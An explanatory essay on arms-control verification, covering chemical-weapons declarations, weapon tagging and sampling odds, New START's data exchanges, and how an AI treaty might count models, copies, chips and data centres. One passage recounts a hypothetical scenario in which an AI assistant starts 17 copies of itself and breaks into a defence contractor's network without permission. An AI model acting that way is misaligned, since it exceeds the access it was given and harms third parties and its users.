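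The two reports can also differ because a cargo that leaves one country in December and arrives in the other in January is counted in different years. The rule on mixtures can cause a mismatch too, because an exporter who made a product knows that it is 32 per cent thiodiglycol and must count it, while the importer may know only its brand name. Importers are also often trading firms with no chemical plant, and may not know that they have to report anything.

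The sender's and receiver's figures match much more closely for Schedule 1 chemicals. Members declared 29 transfers of these chemicals in 2023, and both sides reported 28 of them. There are far fewer shipments to track, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each one. The method resembles New START's notifications, although it tracks shipments rather than individual items. The method would be hard to extend to Schedule 3, where 124 countries traded about 569,000 tonnes.

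The OPCW works with governments to resolve the discrepancies and does not treat them as evidence of a violation. Most may well be clerical errors. However, a real diversion could look the same on paper, and it would have been one of more than 500 discrepancies that year.

### How many plants the OPCW can visit

At the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. The OPCW inspected 200 that year. The last column below shows the number open to inspection divided by the number inspected.

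| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit all at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 and "other" sites for inspection partly at random, so an owner cannot be sure the next visit is decades away. But a company that falsified its records at one of these sites would have about a three per cent chance of being inspected in any one year. The few Schedule 1 facilities get much closer attention.

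In the 200 inspections, inspectors mostly found problems with paperwork. They recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 visits, they recommended that the country add information to its declaration. Declaration errors led to another three visits to plants that were not subject to inspection. These results suggest that many declarations had small omissions, but they provide little evidence about undeclared plants.

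The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and has not fully recovered. Members agreed a budget that would bring inspections back to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. That plan is now in doubt because in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The Times of Israel reported that the OPCW would pause operational activities in December and revise its plans for 2027.

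### Adding a chemical to the list

Until 2020, the schedules did not list the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union had developed in secret. In March 2018, someone used one to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1. Russia made its own proposals that November, and the OPCW had finished evaluating them by 29 January 2019.

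Member states can change the schedules without a full amendment of the treaty, which every state's parliament might have to approve. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation on a proposed change. If it recommends the change and no member state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It takes effect 180 days after the OPCW's head notifies the member states of the approval, so the process takes about a year if the Council uses all its time. If a state objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all the member states.

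The full conference adopted both sets of Novichok proposals on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. They were the first changes to the schedules since the Convention began. Members added four entries, three of which cover whole families of related chemicals, making it harder to escape the list by altering a molecule slightly. The OPCW (2020) reminded members that they had to check whether their own laws needed changing.

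*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from several security treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, that an AI agreement would have to adapt to technical change. The Novichok case illustrates how slowly a treaty's list can change, even after an attack with one of the chemicals in question.

Poisoning somebody with a Novichok already violated the Convention in 2018, before the schedules listed Novichoks, because the Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that the schedules do not list. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people counts as a chemical weapon (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). A laboratory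 that makes a few grams of epibatidine for research still has nothing to declare.

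## Why does numbering each item help inspectors catch a violation?

Missiles can carry serial numbers, unlike chemicals in a tank. In the 1980s, American researchers worked out how much these numbers help an inspector. They were worried about weapons that satellites could not count reliably. Silos and bombers are hard to hide, but the Soviet Union had begun to put long-range missiles on trucks and trains, and cruise missiles were small and easy to conceal.

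Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, started from the advantage of a complete ban, under which one photograph of the weapon proves a violation. If a treaty allows 100 of the weapons, the same photograph does not prove a violation, because the weapon in it may be one of the 100.

Suppose a treaty limits a country to 100 missiles, and the missiles aren't numbered. Inspectors find 30 at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The total is 120, but some missiles may have moved between visits and been counted twice. To prove that the country had more than 100, inspectors would have to count the missiles at every site at the same time. This would take a great many inspectors and escorts. It would also show the inspecting country where every missile was at that moment, information it could use to plan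 a surprise attack.

Fetter and Garwin proposed tagging weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* defines a tag as any built-in or added feature that identifies a particular item. The parties would make as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons and attach one to each weapon. Any untagged weapon would then be a violation, even if inspectors did not know how many weapons the country had. A limit of 100 missiles would become a ban on untagged missiles, and an inspector, a satellite image or a citizen of the country could expose a breach by revealing a single one.

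New START's database worked the same way, since a missile whose number was not on the list should not have existed. According to the U.S. State Department, one purpose of base inspections was to confirm that no undeclared items were there. Numbers could also reveal a swap. If Russia had moved a declared missile to a secret site and put an undeclared one in its place, the total at the base would have stayed the same, but one missile would have had the wrong number.

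### How many items inspectors have to check

Because one unlisted item is enough, inspectors can check a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of a country's missiles is unlisted, and inspectors pick missiles at random and read their numbers. The chance that the first missile is listed is 1 − f. The chance that the first two are both listed is (1 − f) × (1 − f), and the chance that all of n missiles are listed is (1 − f)ⁿ. In every other case the inspectors have found at least one unlisted missile, so their chance of catching the violation is:

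1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the missiles are unlisted, reading the numbers on 18 missiles chosen at random gives inspectors about a 60 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁸) of finding at least one of them. Reading 59 numbers raises the chance to about 95 per cent. The table shows how many checks inspectors need for larger and smaller violations.

| Share of items unlisted | Checks for a 60 per cent chance | Checks for a 95 per cent chance |
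|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 92 | 299 |
| 5 per cent | 18 | 59 |
| 10 per cent | 9 | 29 |

The formula does not include the total number of missiles, so 59 checks do about as well for a force of 100,000 as for one of 1,000. This made tags attractive for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that governments were negotiating in 1990. The treaty was likely to limit more than 140,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons in 21 countries, according to *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990).

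The formula slightly understates the inspectors' chances, because it allows them to pick the same missile twice. Inspectors who never check a missile twice do a little better, since each listed missile they rule out makes the unlisted ones a larger share of the rest. If there are N missiles and U of them are unlisted, the exact chance of finding at least one in n checks is:

1 − [(N − U)/N] × [(N − U − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − U − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

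If five of 100 missiles are unlisted, 18 checks give a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, instead of 60 per cent, and 45 checks are enough to reach 95 per cent. With thousands of missiles, the two formulas give almost the same answer.

Sampling is poor at finding very small violations. If one missile in 1,000 is unlisted, 59 checks have only a 6 per cent chance of finding it. Fetter and Garwin reported general agreement that a hidden stock matters militarily only if it is a sizeable fraction of the permitted force. If that is right, the violations that sampling tends to miss are the less dangerous ones.

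### Why a visit is not a random sample

The formulas assume that inspectors draw each missile at random from the whole force. In practice, inspectors choose a site and check the missiles there. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles at 50 sites, with 20 at each, and 50 of the missiles are unlisted. Three visits cover 60 missiles, and a random sample of 60 from the whole force would have a 96 per cent chance of including an unlisted one. But if the country keeps all 50 unlisted missiles at just three sites, visits to three randomly chosen sites have only a 17 per cent chance of finding any. If it keeps one at each site, the first visit finds one. A country that cheats carefully would therefore keep its unlisted missiles at a few sites.

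Inspectors can improve their odds of catching a violation by choosing sites well. Fetter and Garwin suggested timing short-notice visits to follow up on what satellites had seen, which gives better odds than visiting at random. Inspectors can also visit a larger share of the sites. *Verification of New START* (2010), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, puts the number of Russian sites open to inspection at 35, compared with about 70 under START I. American inspectors could see about half of the 35 sites with 18 visits a year, while the 28 short-notice visits allowed under START I were enough for 40 per cent.

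Under New START, inspectors could check at most ten deployed missiles a year. If 5 per cent of the missiles were unlisted and evenly spread, ten checks would give inspectors about a 40 per cent chance of finding one.

Inspectors could also search open country where mobile missiles patrol. In Fetter and Garwin's example, a country has put 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area and has a 20 per cent chance of spotting each missile there, so the chance of finding a particular missile is only 0.2 per cent. With 100 missiles, however, each inspection has about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one. Four inspections a year would raise that chance to 80 per cent within two years, however many tagged missiles are in the same area.

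### Tags that are hard to copy or move

If a country can copy a tag, it can put a copy on every extra weapon. If it can remove tags without leaving a trace, it can move them from hidden weapons to the ones inspectors are about to see. Fetter and Garwin thought a tag could be removable as long as removing it left a mark. They suggested a glue whose solvent would also make part of the tag melt or change colour.

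The country also has to be unable to separate the tag from the item being limited. A tag on a tank's fender would be little use, because a crew could bolt the same fender to one tank after another and drive them all past the inspectors. Fetter and Garwin would have tagged the turret, which is hard to remove or hide and makes up so much of a tank's value that limiting turrets would amount to limiting tanks. A running copy of an AI model has no comparable part to tag.

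Tags cannot make up for a vague definition. If a treaty limited the number of soldiers and gave each one an identity card, and inspectors met an armed man in uniform without a card, the government might say he was a customs officer. The inspectors could not show a violation unless the treaty made clear who counted as a soldier.

A painted number is easy to copy. Fetter and Garwin discussed tags based on patterns that nobody could reproduce, such as the fibres in a piece of fibreglass or the roughness of a metal surface. An inspector would record the pattern on the first visit and check that it matched on later visits. The pattern would not have to be secret, because knowing what it looked like would not help anyone reproduce it.

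Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, built a tag of this kind to identify missiles. The tag consists of tiny reflective particles in clear adhesive. A camera photographs it while lights shine on it from four angles in turn, and the particles produce a set of reflections that no other tag has. Tolk's *Reflective particle technology for identification of critical components* describes the goal as a tag that a "very determined adversary" could hold for years without managing to copy it or transfer it to another missile. The US Department of Energy had one laboratory develop a design and another try to defeat it. Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, defeated an early version of the particle tag, and Sandia had to improve it.

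An electronic tag could instead hold a list of secret numbers. Each time an inspector queried it, the tag would give the next number and then erase it, and the inspector would check the number against a master list. The inspected country could listen to every exchange but could not forge the tag, because the numbers it had heard would never be used again. The tag's chip would need a shield that destroyed its memory if anyone tried to open it.

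Fetter and Garwin expected negotiating the use of tags to be harder than paying for them. They calculated that tagging 142,000 weapons in Europe would cost about $2 billion even if each tag cost as much as a new car, then about $15,000. But governments would have to agree on unfamiliar devices attached to their weapons, and on proof that the devices contained no transmitters or cameras. One suggestion was to supply twice as many tags as necessary, so that the inspected country could pick half at random and take them apart.

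Warheads are even more sensitive. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, studied a "buddy tag", which stays near a warhead instead of being attached to it. A country would have one buddy tag for each warhead it was allowed. The tag's motion sensor would show whether it had been moved to the site after the inspecting country gave notice of a visit. If inspectors counted more warheads than tags, they would have found a violation without touching a warhead.

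### How plain numbers worked in New START

START I and New START both relied on plain serial numbers instead of Sandia's tag. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of New START objected that because Russia supplied the list, the United States could not confirm that each number was unique.

Fetter and Garwin showed how slowly inspectors might discover duplicated numbers. In their example, a country with 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites builds another 2,000 and paints them with numbers it has already used, never keeping two tanks with the same number at one site. Each week inspectors visit two sites at random and read the numbers on one tank in ten. They catch the country only if two tanks with the same number turn up in that week's sample. The chance of this is about 1.4 per cent a week, or about 50 per cent over a year. If each permitted tank instead carried a tag that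 was impossible to copy, the extra tanks would have no valid tag, and a visit to a single site would have a 98 per cent chance of finding one.

A list of which numbers belong at each site closes most of this gap. At any one site, 400 tanks would have numbers on the site's list and 40 would have numbers listed somewhere else, so an inspector who read the numbers on 40 of the 440 tanks would have the same 98 per cent chance of finding one out of place. Governments may not want to reveal where each weapon is. Fetter and Garwin suggested using encryption in place of a neutral judge who would keep the list secret and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether, for example, tank number 1197 was allowed in a particular zone.

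New START listed each missile's location, and the notifications kept the list current. Suppose Russia had painted 5117, the number of the invented missile in the earlier example, on a second missile. If the database listed 5117 at a repair shop, inspectors who read that number on a canister at a storage site would have found the fraud. Russia could have reported a move to the storage site, but then it would have had to move the original out of the repair shop before inspectors went there.

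However, a country could have serviced the two missiles in turn at a declared workshop under the shared number, as long as it kept the other one hidden. Fetter and Garwin had warned of a related weakness in 1989. If inspectors rely on a tag on the outside of an unsealed canister, a country can put an undeclared missile into it and send that missile through declared sites. They proposed wrapping the canister in a mesh made from a single optical fibre, which would record any cut. New START did not use such a mesh.

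The United States relied on other evidence to make up for this. Satellite images of a missile leaving the factory without the required notice would have exposed a missile with no legitimate number. The Congressional Research Service reported that Russia was then adding only six or seven missiles a year on average, against dozens in the 1980s, which made the factory easier to watch. American inspectors had also counted Russian missiles for 15 years under START I, and any that Russia had hidden before then would have been ageing, probably without proper maintenance.

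Critics still saw a gap in New START because it dropped START I's inspections of mobile missiles returning from exercises, so Russia might have brought back extra missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists judged that the United States would nonetheless detect any militarily significant breach. That was reasonable for Russia in 2010, because its missiles were already well known and its factories were slow. A country that had never been inspected and was building quickly could have exploited plain numbers far more easily.

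### What happens if inspectors never see the weapon

All of these methods work only if inspectors, or at least satellites, have some chance of seeing the weapons. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016) wrote that there was "no silver bullet" for warheads outside the verification regime.

Tags can still make a hidden stock harder to maintain. If inspectors check tags at every declared factory, workshop and test range, a cheating country cannot use those sites for its hidden weapons. It would need a second, secret set of facilities and people to staff them, and each additional person who knew might talk. An accident could also expose an undeclared missile.

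Fetter and Garwin doubted that inspectors at a declared site would ever find an untagged weapon. The inspected country controls access to the site, and if it had something to hide, it would do better to find an excuse to refuse the visit. Tags might even make cheating harder to prove, because other governments might come to regard an untagged weapon as the only acceptable proof, and a cheating country would never let inspectors see one. The inspecting government would more probably have to act on a refused or delayed visit, a damaged tag, or missiles rushed out of a site just before its inspectors arrived.

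## What happened when the New START exchanges stopped?

The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's forces under New START in 2020 and stopped exchanging data in 2023, but the treaty's limits stayed in force until 2026. American officials reported to Congress every year on what they could still tell about Russia's forces, and their reports show how much the inspections and the data exchanges had each contributed to that knowledge.

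| Period | Inspections | Full data exchanges | Notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 to March 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| March to May 2023 | No | No | From the United States only |
| June 2023 to February 2026 | No | No | No |

### Declarations without inspections

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic but kept sending each other notifications and full updates. Each side still knew where the other claimed to keep every missile and how many warheads it claimed to have deployed, though it could no longer send inspectors to check.

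The exchanges continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Figures released that April showed 1,474 Russian warheads on 526 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,515 American warheads on 686, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

Satellites could check some of the exchanged data, but they were much less useful for counting warheads. The pause in inspections was also meant to be temporary, so the chance that inspectors would soon return probably still discouraged governments from sending false figures in 2021.

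That prospect faded on 8 August 2022, when Russia responded to notice of a US inspection by exempting all its sites under a clause that let a country temporarily exempt facilities. Russia blamed unfinished pandemic rules and said that sanctions gave the United States an unfair advantage (Korda 2023, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*). The State Department replied that Russian inspectors could still travel on commercial flights or authorised aircraft, and that Russia's real grievance was the Western response to its invasion. The Kremlin also called the request cynical, alleging that Ukraine had tried to strike the same bases with American help (Bugos 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). In November, Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission that was going to discuss inspections.

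In the last exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, the Arms Control Association reported. This was 75 more than in the spring. The increase could be innocent, since the total rises when a submarine returns from a long overhaul and reloads its missiles. But it showed that routine changes within six months could far exceed the one warhead Russia had to spare.

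On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress it could not certify that Russia was complying with New START. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this was the first time the United States had accused Russia of violating the treaty. The accusation concerned the refused inspections and the cancelled meeting. The department reported a "serious concern" about warhead numbers rather than a violation. It thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. But it could not establish that Russia had stayed under the limit all year, partly because of its "inability to spot-check" Russian figures (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023).

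Russia's declarations still had some value after nearly three years without inspections. American officials could see how close Russia claimed to be to the limit and compare that figure with their own intelligence. But the declared total was only one warhead below the limit, so the declarations could not prove that Russia was under it.

### How both sides stopped sending data

President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. A week later Russia formally told the United States of the suspension and stopped sending notifications. Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and said that future talks must take account of French and British nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed a country to withdraw with three months' notice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement*, but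 it had no provision for suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but had no way to make Russia send the data.

Russia had its own complaint about verification. The United States had altered 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52 bombers so that they would no longer count towards the limits, and Russia said it could not confirm that the work met the treaty's requirements. American officials replied that they had shown Russia the altered equipment and that its inspectors were free to examine it. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, pointed out that a return to full implementation of the treaty, which Russia had suspended, would let Russia pursue this complaint.

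According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States first confirmed that Russia would not send the update due on 30 March, then withheld its own. On 1 June it also stopped sending notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and said it would not share the technical data its missiles transmit during test flights. By then, Russia had received American notifications for three months without sending any. The United States offered to reverse these measures if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not.

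The American government still published a few totals. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research website, reported 1,419 American warheads and 662 deployed missiles and bombers as of 1 March 2023. The Russian column read "Not provided". The State Department said that these totals were only a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia. Russia could not use them to work out which missiles were at which base.

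The unique identifiers were of little use once the database was no longer updated. If Russia had moved the invented missile 5117 in April 2023, the American copy of the database would still have shown it at its old base. If the exchanges had resumed a year later, Russia could have supplied a new database, but the United States would have had no notifications from that year to check it against, so a false entry would have been easier to hide.

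Some notices continued because they did not depend on New START. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Russia promised to keep doing so after it suspended New START. The United States kept sending launch notices, as well as notices of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. These notices reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test or exercise for an attack, but they do not show how many weapons the other has.

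### What the United States could still tell

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) covers 2024, the first full year without any exchanges. It lists the American reductions that year, including six Minuteman III missiles and the first stages of eight Trident II missiles, but the department could not give totals or reductions for Russia.

The department nevertheless had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year, and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. The department called this a serious compliance concern, but did not think it threatened American national security.

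American confidence that Russia was staying within the treaty's limits had been falling since the suspension. According to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, the State Department found no significant Russian activity above the limits as of July 2023, but warned that it would become less confident over time if Russia did not return to verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that in three consecutive annual reports the department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the year.

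According to the 2025 report, the six-monthly updates had given the United States a starting figure for warheads, notifications had helped it adjust that figure, and inspections had let it test Russia's declarations at individual bases. The department argued that satellites and other national technical means could not provide all this on their own. It also admitted that even a full return to verification would have left some uncertainty about the exact number of Russian warheads.

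Others think satellites and intelligence made up for much of the loss. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published as the treaty expired, points out that the American suspicion of a brief, small excess rested on national technical means, since nobody was inspecting Russian bases at the time. If American intelligence could detect an excess of a few warheads in a force of about 1,550, it was monitoring that force very well without Russia's help.

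However, the public evidence does not show that it could. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in 2022, and its total had changed by 75 in the previous six months. An analyst with only those two facts could also have concluded that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit at some point in 2024. The State Department cited Russia's last declared figure, by then more than two years old, as one reason it could not confirm compliance. The rest of its evidence is in a classified annex.

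Relying on intelligence is easier to justify if the aim is only to detect a militarily significant violation. Korda quotes a 2012 study by the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, which found that even a Russian force significantly above the limits would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate. The main reason was that some American missile submarines are always at sea, where they are hard to attack. By this standard, the United States would not need an exact count.

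Some critics thought the treaty's verification had never been good enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank sceptical of the treaty, called the government's reassurances about Russian compliance "wishful thinking". It quoted Paula DeSutter, a former State Department official responsible for verification, who rated the treaty's verifiability "very, very low". If she was right, the United States lost less when the exchanges ended than the State Department claimed, and the earlier findings that Russia was complying deserve less trust.

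### Estimates by independent analysts

Researchers outside government also estimate the size of nuclear forces. In February 2023, Korda put the Russian force at 834 warheads on land-based missiles and 640 on submarines. He assumed about 50 working bombers, each of which the treaty counts as one warhead, for a total of about 1,524. Russia had declared 1,549 five months earlier. Because Korda was writing after Russia had published its total, the close match does not show how accurate such estimates would be without a declared total.

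Analysts can also estimate how many warheads a country could add to its existing missiles. Korda calculated that Russia could add 363 warheads to its land-based missiles, for a total of about 1,197, and 192 to its submarine missiles, for a total of about 832. Three years later, the Federation of American Scientists estimated possible increases of about 400 and 200 to 300, respectively. These estimates depend mainly on how many missiles there are and how many warheads each type can carry. It is harder to know how many warheads are actually on the missiles, which the data exchanges and inspections had addressed.

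Even estimates of American capacity can differ. Korda thought the United States could put up to 950 warheads on its land-based missiles, but the federation's 2026 estimate was 800. The difference of 150 is probably much larger than the "small number" by which Russia may have exceeded the limit in 2024.

### After the treaty expired

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied by the day before the treaty expired. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions but American officials did not, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

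The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Later that month, a senior State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said he knew of no informal agreement to observe the limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia* (2026).

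Russia would have found it hard to check whether the United States was meeting Lavrov's condition. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that American submarine missiles carry an average of four or five warheads each and could carry eight. The US Navy could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads across the fleet over many months, as submarines returned to port. Russian satellites could see the submarines in port, but probably not the extra warheads.

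The United States wants a new agreement to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not limit, and China's growing arsenal. China has more than 600 warheads and says that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, should make large cuts first. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, the three countries' presidents agreed only to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping also proposed a crisis communication mechanism, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

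The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). He said any security agreement would have to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. In 2023, Russia had similarly refused to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. The exchanges had continued through the first year of that war only because both governments still chose to send the data.

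## What does an identifier identify when a model can be copied for free?

While the New START exchanges ran, each number in the database belonged to one missile. Two missiles of the same type might leave the same factory in the same week, with the same length, diameter and range, and be distinguishable only by their numbers.

Every exact copy of a file has the same hash. Suppose a company keeps a model's weights in Dublin and sends copies to Singapore and Ohio. Inspectors who compute the hash at each site learn that all three hold the same model, but not how many copies exist.

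A missile's number therefore distinguishes it from missiles that are otherwise alike, while a hash distinguishes contents that differ even slightly. In arms control, the closest equivalent to a hash is the name of a type. "Trident II" names a design and doesn't indicate how many Trident II missiles the United States has. A hash is much narrower than a type name, because any change to the contents changes the hash, while a Trident II is still a Trident II after a crew replaces one of its parts.

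The argument for tagging weapons relies on any extra weapon having no tag, but an extra copy of an AI model would have the same hash as the permitted copies. If a treaty allowed 100 running copies of a model, inspectors could not identify a 101st by its hash. They would have to count every copy at the same moment, which tags were meant to make unnecessary.

A company could write a different serial number into each copy of a model's weights, but anyone with the file could delete the number or copy it along with the weights. Developers can also train a hidden signal, called a watermark, into a model so that certain inputs produce a recognisable output. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes watermarks as a way for an owner to recognise stolen or altered versions of a model. A watermark can survive some changes that would alter the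 hash, but it is the same in every copy, so it cannot tell copies apart.

### Treaties choose what counts as one item

New START's negotiators also had to decide what to count. The United States keeps and transports its long-range missiles in stages, so the parts of one missile may be in different places. According to the U.S. State Department, the first stage of such a missile counted as the whole missile, so a first stage in a warehouse counted but a spare second stage did not. For missiles kept assembled in launch canisters, the missile and its canister counted as one. Once a canister left the place where it was loaded, it was presumed to contain its missile until a crew launched the missile or removed it for elimination.

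The term "warhead" corresponded even less closely to a physical object. The State Department calls it "a unit of account". Each re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries a weapon back down through the atmosphere, counted as one warhead even if it carried a conventional explosive. Decoys carried beside a nuclear warhead did not count, while each bomber counted as one warhead even if it had nothing on board. The earlier Moscow Treaty of 2002 let each country use its own method to decide which of its warheads were deployed, so the two totals did not have to measure the same thing.

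These rules were useful because both countries applied the same ones and inspectors could check the results, though other ways of counting could also have been correct. The first stage was a sensible choice because it is large, expensive and hard to do without, which is also why Fetter and Garwin preferred to tag a tank's turret. An agreement on AI could likewise define "one model" in several ways, but it would need a unit that inspectors can find and that a country cannot easily multiply.

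### How other researchers count AI systems

Lawyers and philosophers have run into the same problem for other reasons. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a scenario set in 2030 in which someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Together, they connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could count as one AI or as 18, and the other companies' models make the total harder to settle.

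Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to connect each action to a responsible human, and to penalise the AI system that misbehaved. For the second purpose, they would group AI systems by shared goals, because neither a model nor a single copy of it reliably has one set of goals. They would create a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems, and give identifiers to these companies rather than to copies of a model. Each company would have to hold property and buy computing power, and could act in law only by presenting its own digital certificate. The proposal has not been tested in practice, and it depends on AI systems responding to financial penalties as the theory predicts.

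Forecasters also have to choose a unit. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, tries to predict how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals and a personality. He notes that their owners can clone or split them, and that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different "virtual friends". He would count these as a hundred, one for each relationship with a user. Adding up the total computation instead would avoid having to define an individual. He expects there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s, but his range covers several orders of magnitude.

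Philosophers who ask where an AI's mind might be have proposed more units. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the model, the single instance and the persona, meaning the character a model adopts. One difficulty with personas is that two instances of the same persona share no memory, so they can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways to draw the boundary, including by a model's weights, lineage or character.

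Goals and characters may be the right units for assigning blame or moral status, but inspectors could not count them during a visit, so an arms-control agreement would need a more concrete unit.

### Four things an AI agreement could count

| Unit | What an agreement could limit | How inspectors could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Which models a company may have or use | Compute the hash | Keep a copy elsewhere |
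| Running copy | How many copies run at once | Examine the chips in use at one moment | Stop the extra copies before a visit |
| Chip | How many chips there are, and where | Read serial numbers and compare them with a list | Use chips that were never on the list |
| Data centre | The number, size or use of sites | Use satellites, electricity records and visits | Disguise a site, or build many small ones |

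A limit on weights files would be the hardest to enforce. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers have no reliable way to withdraw a model once they have published its weights. Their example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. Its users can alter it as they like, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of published models to remove their safeguards. Even an unpublished file would be easy to hide on a hard drive.

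Running copies are closer to what matters, because a model can only do harm when it is running. They also take up hardware, which limits their number. The 800-gigabyte model from the earlier example would need at least eight chips that hold 100 gigabytes each, so 80,000 such chips could run at most 10,000 copies. But if engineers rounded its weights from two bytes each to one, each copy would fit on four chips, and the same hardware could run up to 20,000. A company at its limit could also send more users to each copy instead of starting another. A limit on copies would therefore only loosely limit how much work a model did.

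Chips are physical objects, so countries could use notifications to keep count of them, as they did for missiles. A chip is more like a launcher than a missile, because it can run any model that fits. New START's negotiators had a similar worry about launchers, that a country could quickly fill an empty silo. A limit on chips would cap how much a country could run at once, whatever models it had stored.

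Data centres are the easiest of the four to see from outside, but there are many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests registering any data centre that uses more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and puts the number of such sites at thousands to tens of thousands. Sites without AI chips might also have to register, because their owners could install some later. Under New START, by comparison, 35 Russian sites were open to inspection. A higher threshold would shorten the list but leave more computing off it. Even a site just below one megawatt could run about 100 copies of the 800-gigabyte model.

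### Baker's case for counting chips

Baker, whose proposals concern large-scale training, chose chips as the thing to track in 2023. He argued that algorithms and data, the other drivers of AI progress, are harder to track. Chips also come from a highly concentrated industry. The leading manufacturers he checked each reported fewer than 20 modern factories.

He worked out in detail how inspectors could verify a country's account of its AI chips, mostly by adapting methods from nuclear treaties. Under his rules, which resemble New START's, every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier. Each country would tell an international organisation the identifier and location of every such chip it had. It would keep the chips at declared factories, data centres, storage sites or disposal sites, except for limited periods in transit.

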